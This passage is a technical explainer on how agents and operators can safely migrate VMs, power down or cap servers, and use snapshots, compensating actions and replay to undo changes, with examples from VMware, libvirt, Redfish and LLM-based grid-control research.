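Processors need a separate check because programs often look up the available instructions at startup and may crash if one later disappears. Ubuntu's *Live migration with libvirt/QEMU* therefore recommends giving each VM only the processor features that every host in the pool has. Libvirt, a widely used tool for managing VMs, can compute this common set from descriptions of the hosts. A VM given every feature of its current host may run faster but can migrate to fewer hosts. The VM's virtual hardware must also stay the same. QEMU, the program that runs the VM under libvirt, keeps it stable through versioned machine types, so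 the two hosts can run different versions of QEMU.

The destination must also reach the VM's disk and network. In the design by Clark and colleagues, the hosts share network storage, where the disk stays, and a local network, so the VM can keep its address. With libvirt, the program that directs the migration also needs to log in to the hosts. Libvirt's *Guest migration* warns that some features may be unavailable when the data travels through libvirt's own tunnel, such as copying disks that the hosts do not share. It is better to find this out before the migration starts.

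Placement rules, such as keeping two copies of a database apart or using only the machines that a software licence covers, are set outside the hypervisor. QEMU can copy a VM to a host where it breaks such a rule without reporting an error, so the agent or the scheduler has to apply the rules itself. If the VM may need to return to host 7 later, the agent should also run all these checks for the return move.

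### Making a slow migration finish

If the copying does not catch up, an agent can cancel and try again at a quieter time, or it can slow the VM down. According to *Analysis of techniques for ensuring migration completion with KVM* (2016), QEMU's throttling first takes away 20 per cent of the VM's processor time. If progress is still too slow, it takes away a further 10 per cent at a time, up to a total of 99 per cent. It slows all of the VM's processors equally, even if a single program is causing the problem. If the VM that changes 1.5 GB per second wrote less in proportion to the cut, the first step would bring it to 1.2 GB per second. That is barely below the speed of the link, so QEMU would probably have to throttle it much further. The migration would then succeed, but users might find the service too slow to use.

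Another option is a time limit. IBM's *Performing a live migration* gives a command that suspends the VM if the migration has not finished within 300 seconds, then copies the remaining memory while the VM is stopped. This lets the copying catch up, but the length of the pause depends on how much memory is left to send. Completing the migration is therefore a poor measure of success if the agent's instructions also rule out an interruption.

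In post-copy migration, the source host pauses the VM, sends its processor and device state, and lets the destination start it at once. The memory follows while the VM runs on the new host. If the VM needs a page that has not arrived, it waits while the destination fetches it from the source. Each page crosses the link at most once after the switch, so the amount left to send has an upper limit, however fast the VM writes to memory. In the tests by Jo and colleagues, post-copy had by far the shortest pauses but slowed VMs by 30 per cent on average, and by more than 90 per cent in some cases.

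Operators can start with pre-copy and switch to post-copy if it takes too long. In a discussion on libvirt's mailing list (2024), a tester asked whether it was reasonable to switch within two seconds of the start, and was told it was not, because almost every memory access would then have to wait for the source host. Completing a full round of pre-copy first leaves fewer pages to fetch. In the example with 0.25 GB of changes per second, 12.8 GB would remain after the first round, which would take about ten seconds to copy.

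### The point of no return

During pre-copy, the VM on the source host stays intact, so if the migration is cancelled, the copying stops and the VM keeps running there. QEMU's migration documentation requires an outgoing migration to leave the source's state unchanged, because timeouts and failures of the destination host "are not unusual". Management software may still revert the migration after all the data has arrived, as long as the VM has not started running on the destination.

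A live migration can be called off until the virtual machine runs its first instruction on the destination host. After that, the machine can accept a customer's order and write it to the shared disk, and the copy on the source host does not reflect that order. If somebody resumed the old copy, both copies would write to the same disk and could corrupt it.

Management software has to hand over a VM correctly even if a message is lost. Libvirt's *QEMU Migration Phases* describes two versions of its protocol. In version 2, the source removes its VM after sending everything, before the destination has finished checking what it received. If that check fails, the destination also removes its copy, and neither host has a usable VM in memory. Version 3 adds a final phase in which the source removes its VM only if the migration succeeded and otherwise resumes it. Libvirt also keeps a migration job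 active on each host during that host's part of the migration, to stop anyone else from changing the VM. An agent that loses contact during the handover should check whether the VM is running on the destination before resuming anything on the source.

| Stage | Where the VM's current state is | What cancelling does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-copy, while the VM runs on the source | Complete on the source | Stops the copying; the VM keeps running |
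| Pre-copy, during the final pause | Complete on the source, nearly complete on the destination | Resumes the VM on the source |
| Post-copy, while pages are still arriving | Split between the two hosts | Libvirt rejects an ordinary cancel command |
| After either method has finished | Complete on the destination | Nothing; going back takes a new migration |

A post-copy migration can no longer be safely called off once the VM starts on the destination, because the newest memory pages are there while others exist only on the source. QEMU's *Postcopy* warns that if either side fails during this phase, the VM is lost. Its disk survives but its memory does not, much as after a power cut. For a VM that had changed all 64 GB of its memory during the first round, this phase would last about 51 seconds at full link speed.

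A broken network connection is less serious. The migration pauses on both sides, and an administrator can set up a new connection and continue. Meanwhile, the VM can keep running on the destination until it needs a page that has not arrived. Libvirt's *virsh* manual describes an option to interrupt a post-copy migration, but this may suspend the VM until the migration resumes. Libvirt's documentation, as quoted in a Red Hat bug report, leaves the response to a failed post-copy to the "upper layer", which could well be the agent. If the agent restarted the VM, it would lose memory that a repaired connection could have saved.

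The cancel command can also fail. Another Red Hat bug report describes a version for ARM processors on which migrations hung in about 10 per cent of attempts to interrupt them. One report is weak evidence about other versions, but it is a reason to check where the VM is running after every cancellation.

Calling off a migration safely also depends on a healthy source host. Clark and colleagues explicitly assume that the source remains stable until the migration commits and that it can resume the VM. An agent can usually rely on this when it is emptying host 7 to save electricity, but if host 7's memory is failing, the agent has less reason to expect a cancelled migration to return the VM safely.

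### Cancelling is different from migrating back

After the switchover, an agent can undo the move only by ordering a second migration in the other direction. The VM from the first example would need another 64 seconds and another pause, and the copying would have to catch up again. If the new host is overloaded, the second migration may be slower than the first, because the copying competes with the work that is causing the overload.

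Migrating back also keeps everything the VM has done on the new host, which is usually what the operator wants. If it processed 500 orders there, those orders are kept. But if its database was corrupted there, the database stays corrupted, and restoring an earlier version would require a snapshot or backup.

Suppose an agent is moving all five VMs off host 7, and the operator stops it when three have moved and the fourth is still copying. Cancelling leaves the fourth and fifth VMs on host 7, but moving the first three back requires new migrations. A plan that includes rollback should therefore keep host 7 powered on, with enough free memory to take the VMs back, until they have run reliably under load on their new hosts.

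### GPUs and other attached devices

GPUs make live migration much harder because the hypervisor's tracking of ordinary memory does not cover a GPU's own memory and internal state. According to *MaLV-OS* (2025), public clouds mostly use passthrough, which gives a VM direct access to a physical GPU. This is fast, but *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) points out that it ties each GPU to a single VM.

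Google Cloud does not live-migrate VMs with GPUs. Its *Live migration process during maintenance events* states that owners must let these VMs stop for maintenance and can choose to have them restart afterwards. Most of these VMs get 60 minutes' notice, but those on the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra machine types get 10. A training job on one of these three types has to save its progress within those 10 minutes or lose the work done since its last checkpoint. Google Cloud's *host maintenance overview* describes the shutdown as a signal to shut down, a 60-second wait and then a forced stop.

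Some other systems can move a running VM with a GPU. *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of migration methods, reports that NVIDIA's vGPU technology supports this, as does Windows Server 2025 for partitioned GPUs, though with reported difficulties. gMig, a research system for Intel GPUs, paused VMs for an average of 119 milliseconds on Linux and 302 on Windows, but it had to wait for the GPU's current tasks to finish, which makes it impractical for long computations. *OrigaMIG* (2026) combines VM placement with live migration for partitioned NVIDIA GPUs. An agent therefore has to check whether the exact combination of GPU, driver and hypervisor supports live migration, and cannot assume that a VM with a GPU will move because an ordinary one did.

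Google's exceptions also include VMs with the company's TPU chips, servers rented without a hypervisor, most VMs with encrypted memory, and machines that use RDMA, a fast form of networking that gives computers direct access to each other's memory. Google can copy most local disks along with the VM. But if the owner has configured such a VM to stop for maintenance instead of migrating, the data on its local disk is lost. An agent that sees only that the VM "will restart automatically" could miss this loss.

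## What must be checked before power is cut or limited?

Once the last VM has left host 7, the agent can switch the host off. It could have cancelled each migration until near the end, but it has almost no time to cancel a power command. If the agent picked the wrong host or overlooked a VM, everything running there may stop within seconds, so it must do nearly all the checking before it sends the command.

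### How a power command reaches a server

In most servers, out-of-band power control goes through a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection. Management software usually sends it commands using either IPMI, an older standard based on short binary messages, or Redfish, which uses web requests. VMware's power manager can use IPMI, HP's own controller (iLO) or Wake-on-LAN, a network message that starts a sleeping machine but cannot switch one off.

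A Redfish request to shut a server down looks like this:

```
POST /redfish/v1/Systems/1/Actions/ComputerSystem.Reset
{ "ResetType": "GracefulShutdown" }
```

In the request format that Lenovo's *POST* gives for the company's servers, only the controller's network address identifies the machine. An agent that has host 8's address on file for host 7 would therefore send a valid request to the wrong server. Before sending the request, the agent should read the server's serial number through the same address and compare it with the one the inventory lists for host 7.

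DMTF, the industry body that publishes Redfish, defines fifteen reset types. These matter most here:

| Reset type | What happens | What an agent could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GracefulShutdown | The operating system closes programs and connections, then the power goes off. | Assuming that the server is off because the controller accepted the request. |
| ForceOff | The power goes off at once. | Using it on a server that is still writing data. |
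| PowerCycle | The power goes off and on again inside the server. | Sending it to a server that is meant to stay off. |
| FullPowerCycle | The server behaves as if someone had pulled out the mains cable and put it back. | Losing contact with the controller, which may restart too. |
| Hibernate | The server saves its state to disk, then powers off. | Expecting every server to support it. |

A graceful shutdown depends on the operating system. On Lenovo's servers, the controller triggers the system's power-button action, which an administrator may have set to do something else or nothing. The agent therefore has to keep reading the server's power state until it changes to "Off". If it is still "On" after ten minutes, the server could be waiting for a database to finish writing, so the agent should treat a forced power-off as a new operation that needs its own approval.

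Under DMTF's definition, a PowerCycle request turns on a server that is already off. If a technician has shut host 7 down to replace a part, an agent trying to restart it could turn it on while the technician is working inside.

Servers don't have to support every reset type. Lenovo lists seven, which don't include PowerCycle, FullPowerCycle or Hibernate, so an agent needs to check which types a particular server accepts before it plans to use one.

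### Why switching the power back on is not a rollback

A server loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off. Restarting it brings back the hardware and whatever is on its disks, but not the programs, user sessions or unfinished calculations that were in memory.

A forced power-off can also destroy data that a program has already reported as saved. The operating system may keep newly written data in memory before sending it to the disk (for about 30 seconds by default on Linux), and the disk may then hold it in its own cache. If the power fails before the data is permanently stored, the disk may contain the old version of the file or a mixture of old and new. Databases reduce this risk by forcing a log of each transaction onto the disk before confirming the transaction, then replaying the log after a crash. This protection can fail if the disk reports a write as permanent while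 the data is still in a cache that loses its contents without power.

Moving the VMs off the host first avoids most of these losses. But in some clusters the hosts' own disks form a shared storage pool, and host 7 still holds data for the other hosts after its VMs have moved. The agent has to check that enough copies of that data exist elsewhere and that the storage software isn't rebuilding one.

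The host may also fail to start again. An ageing power supply can break when it switches on, an encrypted disk may wait for a passphrase, and a bad boot setting can go unnoticed for months because it takes effect only at the next start. A host that last restarted a year ago could have a year of untested changes to its boot settings. A reasonable test is to restart it while it is running no workloads and the other hosts have spare capacity, so that any failure happens at a convenient time.

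Hibernation is closer to being reversible because the server saves its memory to disk and can reload it later. Redfish also defines Sleep, which keeps the state in memory at low power but loses it if mains power fails. Even if the server wakes with its state intact, other computers may have dropped their connections to it or moved its work to another machine.

### How VMware simulates a host's removal

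VMware's power manager tests each switch-off on a model of the cluster before recommending it. Gulati, Shanmuganathan and colleagues (2012), in *VMware Distributed Resource Management*, describe the method, which was already in a commercial product:

1. The software measures how busy each host is. For power-off decisions, it takes the average demand over the last 40 minutes and adds two standard deviations, so a fluctuating load counts as a heavier one.
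2. It continues only if some hosts are below 45 per cent of their capacity for processors and some for memory, and none is above 81 per cent for either.
3. It picks a candidate host and computes where the VMs would go if that host were entering standby. If they can't all move, it rejects the candidate.
4. It compares the simulated cluster with the present one. The switch-off has to reduce the amount of underused capacity without making any overload worse.
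5. It weighs the electricity saved against the cost of moving the VMs away and back, and the risk of running short while the host is off or starting up.

Suppose a host averages 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 6 points. The software counts it as 42 per cent busy, which is low enough to classify it as underused. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the host would count as 50 per cent busy and would no longer qualify.

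The last step is deliberately strict. The software assumes demand will stay steady for a while and then jump to a "worst-case" value, which is the average over the past hour plus three standard deviations. By default, the benefit must be at least 40 times the cost. Gulati and colleagues chose this factor because customers did not want to give up performance to save power. For the same reason, the software uses only the last five minutes of data to decide whether to switch a host on, so it reacts faster to rising demand than to falling demand.

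Switching off a single idle host saves a modest amount of energy. Gulati and colleagues note that an idle data-centre server often draws more than 60 per cent of its peak power. At that rate, a server with a peak of 500 watts draws at least 300 watts when idle, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour night. One failed restart could easily cost more than the electricity saved by switching the server off every night for a year.

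VMware's software estimates how much memory a VM needs by sampling its memory pages and counting how many the VM touches within a certain period. If a VM with 16 GB touches 40 per cent of the sampled pages, the software estimates its active memory at 6.4 GB. Using this estimate lets more VMs share a host, but the VM may later use the other 9.6 GB. When the software places a newly started VM, which has no history, it assumes the VM needs the full 16 GB.

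The power manager in vSphere 8.0 still follows the same basic cycle, according to VMware's documentation. Packt's *Using distributed power management* describes two modes an administrator can choose between, a manual mode in which a person applies each recommendation and an automatic mode in which the software does. An agent could use the same arrangement by letting the tested software compute the recommendation and asking a person about anything the software can't detect.

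### How much spare capacity is enough?

Suppose a cluster has four hosts, A to D, each with 256 GB of memory. Their VMs use 150, 140, 120 and 60 GB respectively, 470 GB in total. Host D is the natural one to switch off because its VMs use the least memory. The other three hosts have 358 GB free, so D's VMs will fit easily.

But the operator also needs the cluster to survive the failure of another host. If $N$ is the number of hosts, $C$ the memory of each, $L$ the total load, $k$ the number switched off and $f$ the number that fail, the share of the remaining memory in use is

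$$u = \frac{L}{(N-k-f)\,C}.$$

| Hosts switched off | Memory in use | After one more host fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470 of 1,024 GB (46%) | 470 of 768 GB (61%) |
| One | 470 of 768 GB (61%) | 470 of 512 GB (92%) |
| Two | 470 of 512 GB (92%) | 470 GB of load for 256 GB of memory |

With two hosts off, the cluster would seem to work normally until one of the other two failed, and then 214 GB of load would not fit on the last host. With one host off, the cluster would have just enough total memory to survive a failure. But if each host needs a tenth of its memory for the hypervisor and a safety margin, the two hosts left after a failure can offer VMs only 460.8 GB, which is less than the 470 GB they need. In that case, the agent should leave all four hosts on.

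These totals hide several other problems.

**Each VM must fit on one of the remaining hosts.** Suppose the 120 GB on host C belongs to a single database VM. If C fails while D is on, D has 196 GB free and can restart it. If D is off and its VMs have moved to C, a failure of C leaves 106 GB free on A and 116 GB on B. The total of 222 GB exceeds the 180 GB needed, but neither host has room for the database. Moving a small VM from B to A would make room, and VMware's software can make such moves after a failure, but the database stays down until the move is done. The software can also reserve space in advance in blocks of the right size, called "spare VMs".

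**Quorum.** Many databases and storage systems work only while a majority of their members can reach each other. Suppose a database has three members, one each on A, B and D. Moving D's member to B keeps all three running, but a failure of B would then take out two of them and stop the database. A placement rule that keeps the members apart would block this move.

**Shared power feeds.** If A and B get their electricity from one feed and C and D from another, a single fault can shut down two hosts. With all four on, losing the first feed leaves 512 GB for the 470 GB of load. If D is already off, only C keeps running. Servers with two power supplies on separate feeds avoid this, as long as both supplies work and either feed can carry the full electrical load.

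A switched-off host can't serve as a spare until it has started. If a host takes ten minutes to start and two are off when a third fails, at least 214 GB of VMs will be down for those ten minutes, even if everything starts at the first attempt. Gulati and colleagues count this delay against switching a host off.

The agent also needs to repeat the calculation for processors and network links, since a cluster with enough memory may be short of either. Ordinary code can do each check. A cluster of twelve hosts has only 12 possible single failures and 66 pairs, so a program can test them all and the agent doesn't have to guess which matter.

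### Limiting power instead of cutting it

A power cap limits how much electricity a server may draw. When the server approaches the limit, its hardware slows the processors. The VMs keep running and their memory stays intact, so a cap is much easier to reverse than switching the server off. Lifting the cap restores the speed, but it doesn't recover requests that timed out while the server was slow.

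The effect of a power cap on users depends on how busy the server is. If a cap reduces processor speed by a quarter, a service that used half of the processor's capacity would now use two thirds, and users might not notice. A service that used 80 per cent would need 107 per cent of the reduced capacity, so its queue would grow until demand fell or somebody lifted the cap. A what-if simulation therefore has to use each host's capped capacity rather than the figure on its specification sheet.

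Large AI training jobs are a special case because they rely on thousands of accelerators working closely in sync, as Cruzes explains. Slowing one server may therefore leave many others waiting for it. The jobs' power draw also swings quickly, so a cap based on average readings could take effect far more often than expected.

A cap can also be too low, because a server needs some minimum power however slowly its processors run. Under DCMI, an extension of IPMI for data centres, an administrator can configure a server to switch off if it can't stay under its limit. An agent should read this setting before it applies a cap, since the cap could otherwise cause the outage the agent was trying to avoid.

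Capping servers' power and switching servers off affect each other when several servers share a power budget. *CloudPowerCap* (2014) describes a system built into VMware's resource scheduler that gives the budget of switched-off servers to those still running, and takes it back when the switched-off servers are needed again. This can let a busy server run faster without moving any VMs off it. The evaluation used a simulator.

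Before an agent starts a host that shares a power budget with others, it has to lower the other hosts' caps and confirm from the meters that their consumption has fallen. Suppose hosts A, B, C and D share 1,600 watts, and each has a cap of 400. When D is turned off, the system raises the other three caps to 533 watts. If an agent then turns D on before lowering those caps, the four hosts could draw almost 2,000 watts and trip a breaker, which would cut power to all of them. The agent should also check that A, B and C can handle their work at the lower cap, because the usual reason for starting D is that they are already busy.

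### Cooling plant and electricity grids

Moving VMs onto fewer hosts also concentrates heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, so a plan that stays within a rack's electricity supply may still exceed its cooling capacity.

In 2018, Google and DeepMind described the checks on a learned controller that ran cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the controller read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose settings within a list of safety limits. It excluded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them. If the controller broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could take over at any time. DeepMind and Google later tested a learned controller with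 Trane Technologies, a building-systems company, and in 2022 reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at the two test facilities.

This fallback works because ordinary cooling controls can take over while the pumps are running. A server that has lost power has no comparable fallback until it restarts.

Grid operators face a problem closer to the four-host example, because when they disconnect a power line, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload. Before disconnecting a line, they use a power-flow solver to compute the new flows and voltages. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must also stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, so the solver repeats the calculation with each element removed in turn.

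Language-model agents can now run these tools. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built a system at Argonne National Laboratory in which a language model interprets the request and plans the work, while a conventional solver does the calculations. They tested it with six models on standard simulated grids. All six solved the basic generator-scheduling problem on a grid with 118 connection points (buses). When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported 165 per cent.

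The researchers had no reference answer for this second task, so agreement among five models is only moderate evidence that they were right. *GridMind* is also meant to take every number from the solver, which makes the disagreement harder to dismiss. In a sample session in the paper, the solver reported success even though generation was 374 megawatts below demand. A valid solution can't have such a gap unless power is imported or customers are disconnected. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested that it might be a reporting error. An automatic gate should reject such a result instead of passing it on with a note.

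Agents seem weaker when they have to decide which failures to test. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents had 80 solver runs to find the 20 worst of 1,035 double outages on a simulated grid. GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of them on average, while a simple script found 52 per cent by testing the most heavily loaded lines first. None of the four language models tried to adjust the generators to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for it. The script's better result is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to ordinary code, at least where that code already does better.

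*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults. A planner proposes a series of actions, preferring to operate switches, then to use batteries, and only then to disconnect customers. Other agents carry out the plan on a copy of the network and run the solver again. If the plan has not helped, the system restores the copy and the planner tries again. Four of the six language models resolved every test scenario, and the two smallest resolved 63 and 44 per cent.

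All of this took place on simulated networks with up to 69 buses, and the rollback restores only the simulated copy. On a real grid, it could not undo an outage that customers had already experienced. The final check also doesn't test what happens if another line fails after the repair, so a repair could pass and still break the N-1 rule.

Repeated testing seems necessary. *GridDebugAgent*, a system described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), diagnoses a simulated grid, tries a repair and checks the result in a loop. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only one attempt, it fixed every violation in 23 per cent of cases in one group of tests and in none of the cases in the other two. Newer models may do better on the first attempt.

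A solver can also sit between the agent and the equipment, as an execution gateway would. In the design by Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, the gateway releases action $a$ in state $x$ only if

$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{schema}(a)] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{f}(x,a) \in \mathcal{S}] = 1,$$

which means that the command has a valid form and that the state predicted by the model, $\hat{f}(x,a)$, lies in the set of safe states $\mathcal{S}$. Otherwise nothing happens on the grid, and a person receives a list of the limits the action would have broken.

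Rafy tested this on a simulated 14-bus grid, using a random generator of good and bad commands in place of a language model. In 500 simulated attacks, the generator produced 421 unsafe actions. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through, while the solver check blocked them all. But the test used the same grid model to label actions unsafe and to block them, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works as written.

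The more useful test gave the checker wrong information. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than the model assumed, the checker accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. Even with a 5 per cent error, it accepted 10 per cent of them. Errors of up to 20 per cent in the measured load at each bus had less effect, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With those errors, the checker accepted 5.6 per cent of unsafe actions.

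A power check for servers would have the same weakness if its capacity figures were too high, as in the four-host example, where a tenth of the memory was missing. Operators can allow for such errors with a wider margin, but then the check will also block some safe switch-offs.

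## What does a snapshot bring back, and what does it leave out?

If an agent deletes or corrupts data, the operator can recover it only from a copy made earlier. A snapshot, which saves the state of a disk, a VM or a configuration at one moment, is the quickest copy to make. Storage software can usually snapshot even a very large disk within seconds, because it copies almost no data at that point.

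### How copy-on-write works

A disk stores data in numbered blocks. When an operator takes a copy-on-write snapshot, the software notes which blocks make up the disk and leaves them where they are. It copies a block only when a program is about to overwrite it for the first time. Suppose a tiny disk has four blocks, which contain A, B, C and D:

| Time | Event | Live disk | Reserve area |
|---|---|---|---|
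| 12:00 | The operator takes a snapshot. | A B C D | empty |
| 12:05 | A program writes X to block 2. | A X C D | B |
| 12:10 | The program writes Y to block 2. | A Y C D | B |
| 12:15 | The program writes Z to block 4. | A Y C Z | B, D |

To restore the noon version, the software copies B and D back over Y and Z. It didn't need to copy anything before the 12:10 write because the noon contents of block 2 were already in the reserve area. Nobody can recover X, since the program wrote it after the snapshot and replaced it five minutes later.

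Many VM platforms use a variant that leaves the old blocks untouched and writes new data to a separate file. To restore the snapshot, the platform discards that file.

With either method, A and C exist in only one place, so a disk failure destroys the snapshot along with the live data. An independent backup is a complete copy on separate storage. It survives that failure, but it takes longer to make and usually longer to restore.

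### What happens to data in memory

Programs keep some of their data in memory, and the three common kinds of snapshot treat it differently:

| Kind | What the software saves | What happens after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-consistent | The disk exactly as it stands | The VM starts as if after a power cut, and its databases have to repair themselves from their logs. |
| Application-consistent | The disk, once programs have written out their pending data and paused new writes | The VM starts from a clean state, without whatever was only in memory. |
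| Memory-inclusive | The disk, the memory and the state of the processors | Programs continue from the middle of what they were doing. |

A crash-consistent snapshot can be unusable if a database keeps its log on one disk and its data on another. If the snapshot software saves the log disk at noon and the data disk two seconds later, the data may include changes that are missing from the log, and the database may fail to repair itself. To prevent this, the software has to save both disks at the same instant.

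*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for an e-mail server. The system pauses the server before each snapshot. Brown and Patterson also assume that the server writes every permanent change to disk before it replies to the user. If it replied first, a restore could lose a message that the server had already confirmed.

Snapshots that include memory take longer, since saving 64 GB at 1 GB per second takes more than a minute. They also preserve faults. If a program has been leaking memory for a week, the restored VM will still be short of memory. Its network connections will probably fail too, because the computers at the other end will have closed them.

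### What a snapshot costs

The reserve area grows with the number of different blocks that programs overwrite. On a 500 GB disk, a database that rewrites the same 10 GB all day needs about 10 GB of reserve, but a job that re-encrypts the whole disk needs all 500 GB. When the space runs out, some products invalidate the snapshot and others stop the VM from writing. An agent should check the free space before starting a change that rewrites a lot of data.

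Copy-on-write also slows writes. The first time a program overwrites a block, the software has to read the old contents, write them to the reserve area and then write the new data, three operations instead of one. Putting new data in a separate file avoids the copying, but if an operator keeps many snapshots, the software may have to search a long chain of files to find a block.

Restoring a snapshot can be fast, but it may destroy newer ones. On the storage server that Brown and Patterson used, the built-in restore took 8 seconds regardless of the number of mail accounts. It also deleted every snapshot newer than the restored one, so an operator who picked the wrong snapshot could not return to a newer one. The researchers worked around this by saving the current state first and then copying the old files over it, which took 590 seconds for 10,000 accounts. Hardware has changed since 2003,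 but it is still worth checking whether a restore deletes later snapshots before letting an agent start a restore.

The largest loss from restoring a snapshot is often the good work done since it was taken. Suppose a shop takes 40 orders a minute. The operator takes a snapshot at 22:00, an agent corrupts the price list at 22:05, and the operator restores the disk at 23:30. The price list is correct again, but 3,600 orders are gone. If the operator knows exactly what the agent damaged, it would be better to attach the snapshot as a second disk and copy only the price list from it.

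### Other ways to go back

An operator who declares infrastructure in files can reapply an earlier version of those files. This restores settings such as a replica count, but not data. In the earlier Terraform example, changing the encryption setting back to false would not recover the orders, because Terraform would replace the disk with another empty one.

An agent can also undo its actions by working backwards through a log of them, as the research system STRATUS does with its undo stack. The log has to include the old value of everything the agent changed. Even then, restoring an old value can erase a change that someone else has made since. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem with the example of a shop's stock.

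Memory reservations have the same problem. Suppose host 3 has 200 GB free. An agent reserves 48 GB and another user then reserves 32 GB, which leaves 120 GB. If the agent undoes its step by resetting the free memory to 200 GB, the record loses the other user's reservation. If it releases its 48 GB instead, the record correctly shows 168 GB free.

Releasing the 48 GB is a compensating action, a new operation that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed using such actions because a long database transaction can keep many shorter ones waiting. In a saga, other users' transactions can run between the steps of the long one, $T_1$ to $T_n$. If the series fails after step $k$, the database runs the matching compensations in reverse order, from $C_k$ to $C_1$:

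$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

The agent might reserve memory on host 3, migrate a VM there from host 7 and then power off host 7. If the power command fails, the agent migrates the VM back and then releases the memory. If it released the memory first, another VM could claim memory that the migrated VM is still using.

*Saga Pattern*, from arc42, warns that a compensating action may fail, and that a step that seemed to time out may succeed after its compensation has run, such as a charge that arrives after the refund. Similarly, a delayed power-on command could restart a server that the agent has just shut down.

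The set of resources a command applies to may also change before the agent undoes it. Suppose an agent lowers the priority of every VM labelled "batch", and a colleague then adds a VM with that label. If the agent reverses its change by raising the priority of every VM labelled "batch", it also alters the new one. The agent should therefore record which VMs it changes, so that it can restore only those.

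Stonebraker and colleagues recommend placing any step that cannot be undone at the end of a workflow, and splitting up a workflow that has several such steps. They estimate from experience that the normal steps make up about 10 per cent of an application's code, and that handling errors and crashes takes the other 90 per cent. This suggests that an agent writing its own recovery steps during an incident has a lot to get right.

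### Rewind, repair, replay

Stonebraker and colleagues define a correct recovery as one that gives the same result as restoring everything to the moment the failed workflow began and then rerunning everyone else's work. Compensating actions alone do not guarantee this. Brown and Patterson's e-mail system follows much the same idea, in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system restores a snapshot of the whole server, including the operating system.
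2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause of the problem, for example by correcting a setting or replacing the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out the users' logged requests again on the repaired server.

A separate program in front of the mail server records requests from users and outside senders, rather than what the server did in response. If a badly configured spam filter has been deleting good messages for six hours, replaying these requests sends the messages through the corrected filter. A log inside the mail server might not include messages that the server wrongly refused.

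The replay can contradict what people have already seen. If a message that a user has read is missing or different afterwards, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a sender has already received a final notice that delivery failed, the system does not deliver that message during the replay, because the sender may have acted on the notice. The system therefore delays final notices, typically for four hours, to give the operator time to find and correct a mistake. Meanwhile, it notifies the sender that delivery failed but that the server will try again.

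In a test with 10,000 simulated accounts, the system added 62 milliseconds to the shortest mail-delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail. Its log would grow by about 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, excluding the useless data that a bug added. The replay ran 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load, so recovering half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes, plus almost 10 minutes for the rewind.

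These measurements show that the method's overhead was acceptable for e-mail, but Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether it helps operators recover from mistakes. Other services also need their own code to interpret requests, and writing that code for e-mail took about two months of one person's work. An online shop would probably be harder, because replaying an order must not charge the customer twice.

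### What a restore cannot reach

A restore changes only the storage that the snapshot covers. Suppose an agent's script mistakenly e-mails 2,000 customers to say that their accounts will close. Restoring the VM leaves those e-mails in the customers' inboxes but removes the record that the script sent them, so the script might send them again. Payments raise the same problem, since the money has moved but the restored database has no record of the transfer.

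A restore also can't make an exposed password secret again. If an agent copies a database password into a public log, the operator has to change the password. If the operator later restores a snapshot from before the leak, the old password may start working again and would have to be replaced a second time.

A replica in another data centre may not help either. It typically copies every change to the main database, including deletions, so it may lose the same orders within seconds. Once the operator restores the main database, the two no longer match, and the operator may have to rebuild the replica.

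Other services can also depend on changes that the restore removes. Suppose an agent moves the VMs from host 7 to host 3, and an operator then restores the control plane's database to its state before the move. The database now lists the VMs on host 7, although they are running on host 3. If the control plane acts on this record, it may start second copies on host 7 that write to the same disks as the originals.

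Brown and Patterson noted in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that it is hard to tell which changes a system can recover from. Before a change, an operator can at least list the outside people and services that will receive something from it. For those effects, the plan needs either a compensating action, such as a correction sent to the 2,000 customers, or approval from someone who accepts that the effects are permanent.

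### When a rollback removes later fixes

Rolling back software can also remove improvements unrelated to the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). Suppose version 42 of a service introduced a slow memory leak and version 50 closed a security hole. If the operator notices the leak at version 60 and goes back to version 41, the leak stops but the security hole returns.

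Google expects this to happen more often as AI tools speed up programming, because dozens of changes may go live before anyone notices a fault. The company proposes two alternatives:

- **Feature flags and dynamic configuration** let operators switch off a faulty part of a program immediately, without replacing the whole version.
- **AI-assisted fix-forward** means that a model writes and deploys a patch for the fault, and all the later changes stay in place.

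The paper doesn't report how well feature flags or patches work. A feature flag helps only if developers put one around the faulty code beforehand, and it doesn't repair data that the code has already damaged. A patch written during an outage is a new change with little testing, so it needs its own canary release and rollback plan. Operators still need rollback, but where a flag exists, it is probably the safest thing to try first because it is easy to switch back.

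### Recovering part of an agent's work

When an agent fails halfway through a task, recovery may mean keeping some of its completed steps and undoing others. Two systems from 2026 use ordinary code for much of this recovery instead of leaving it all to the agent.

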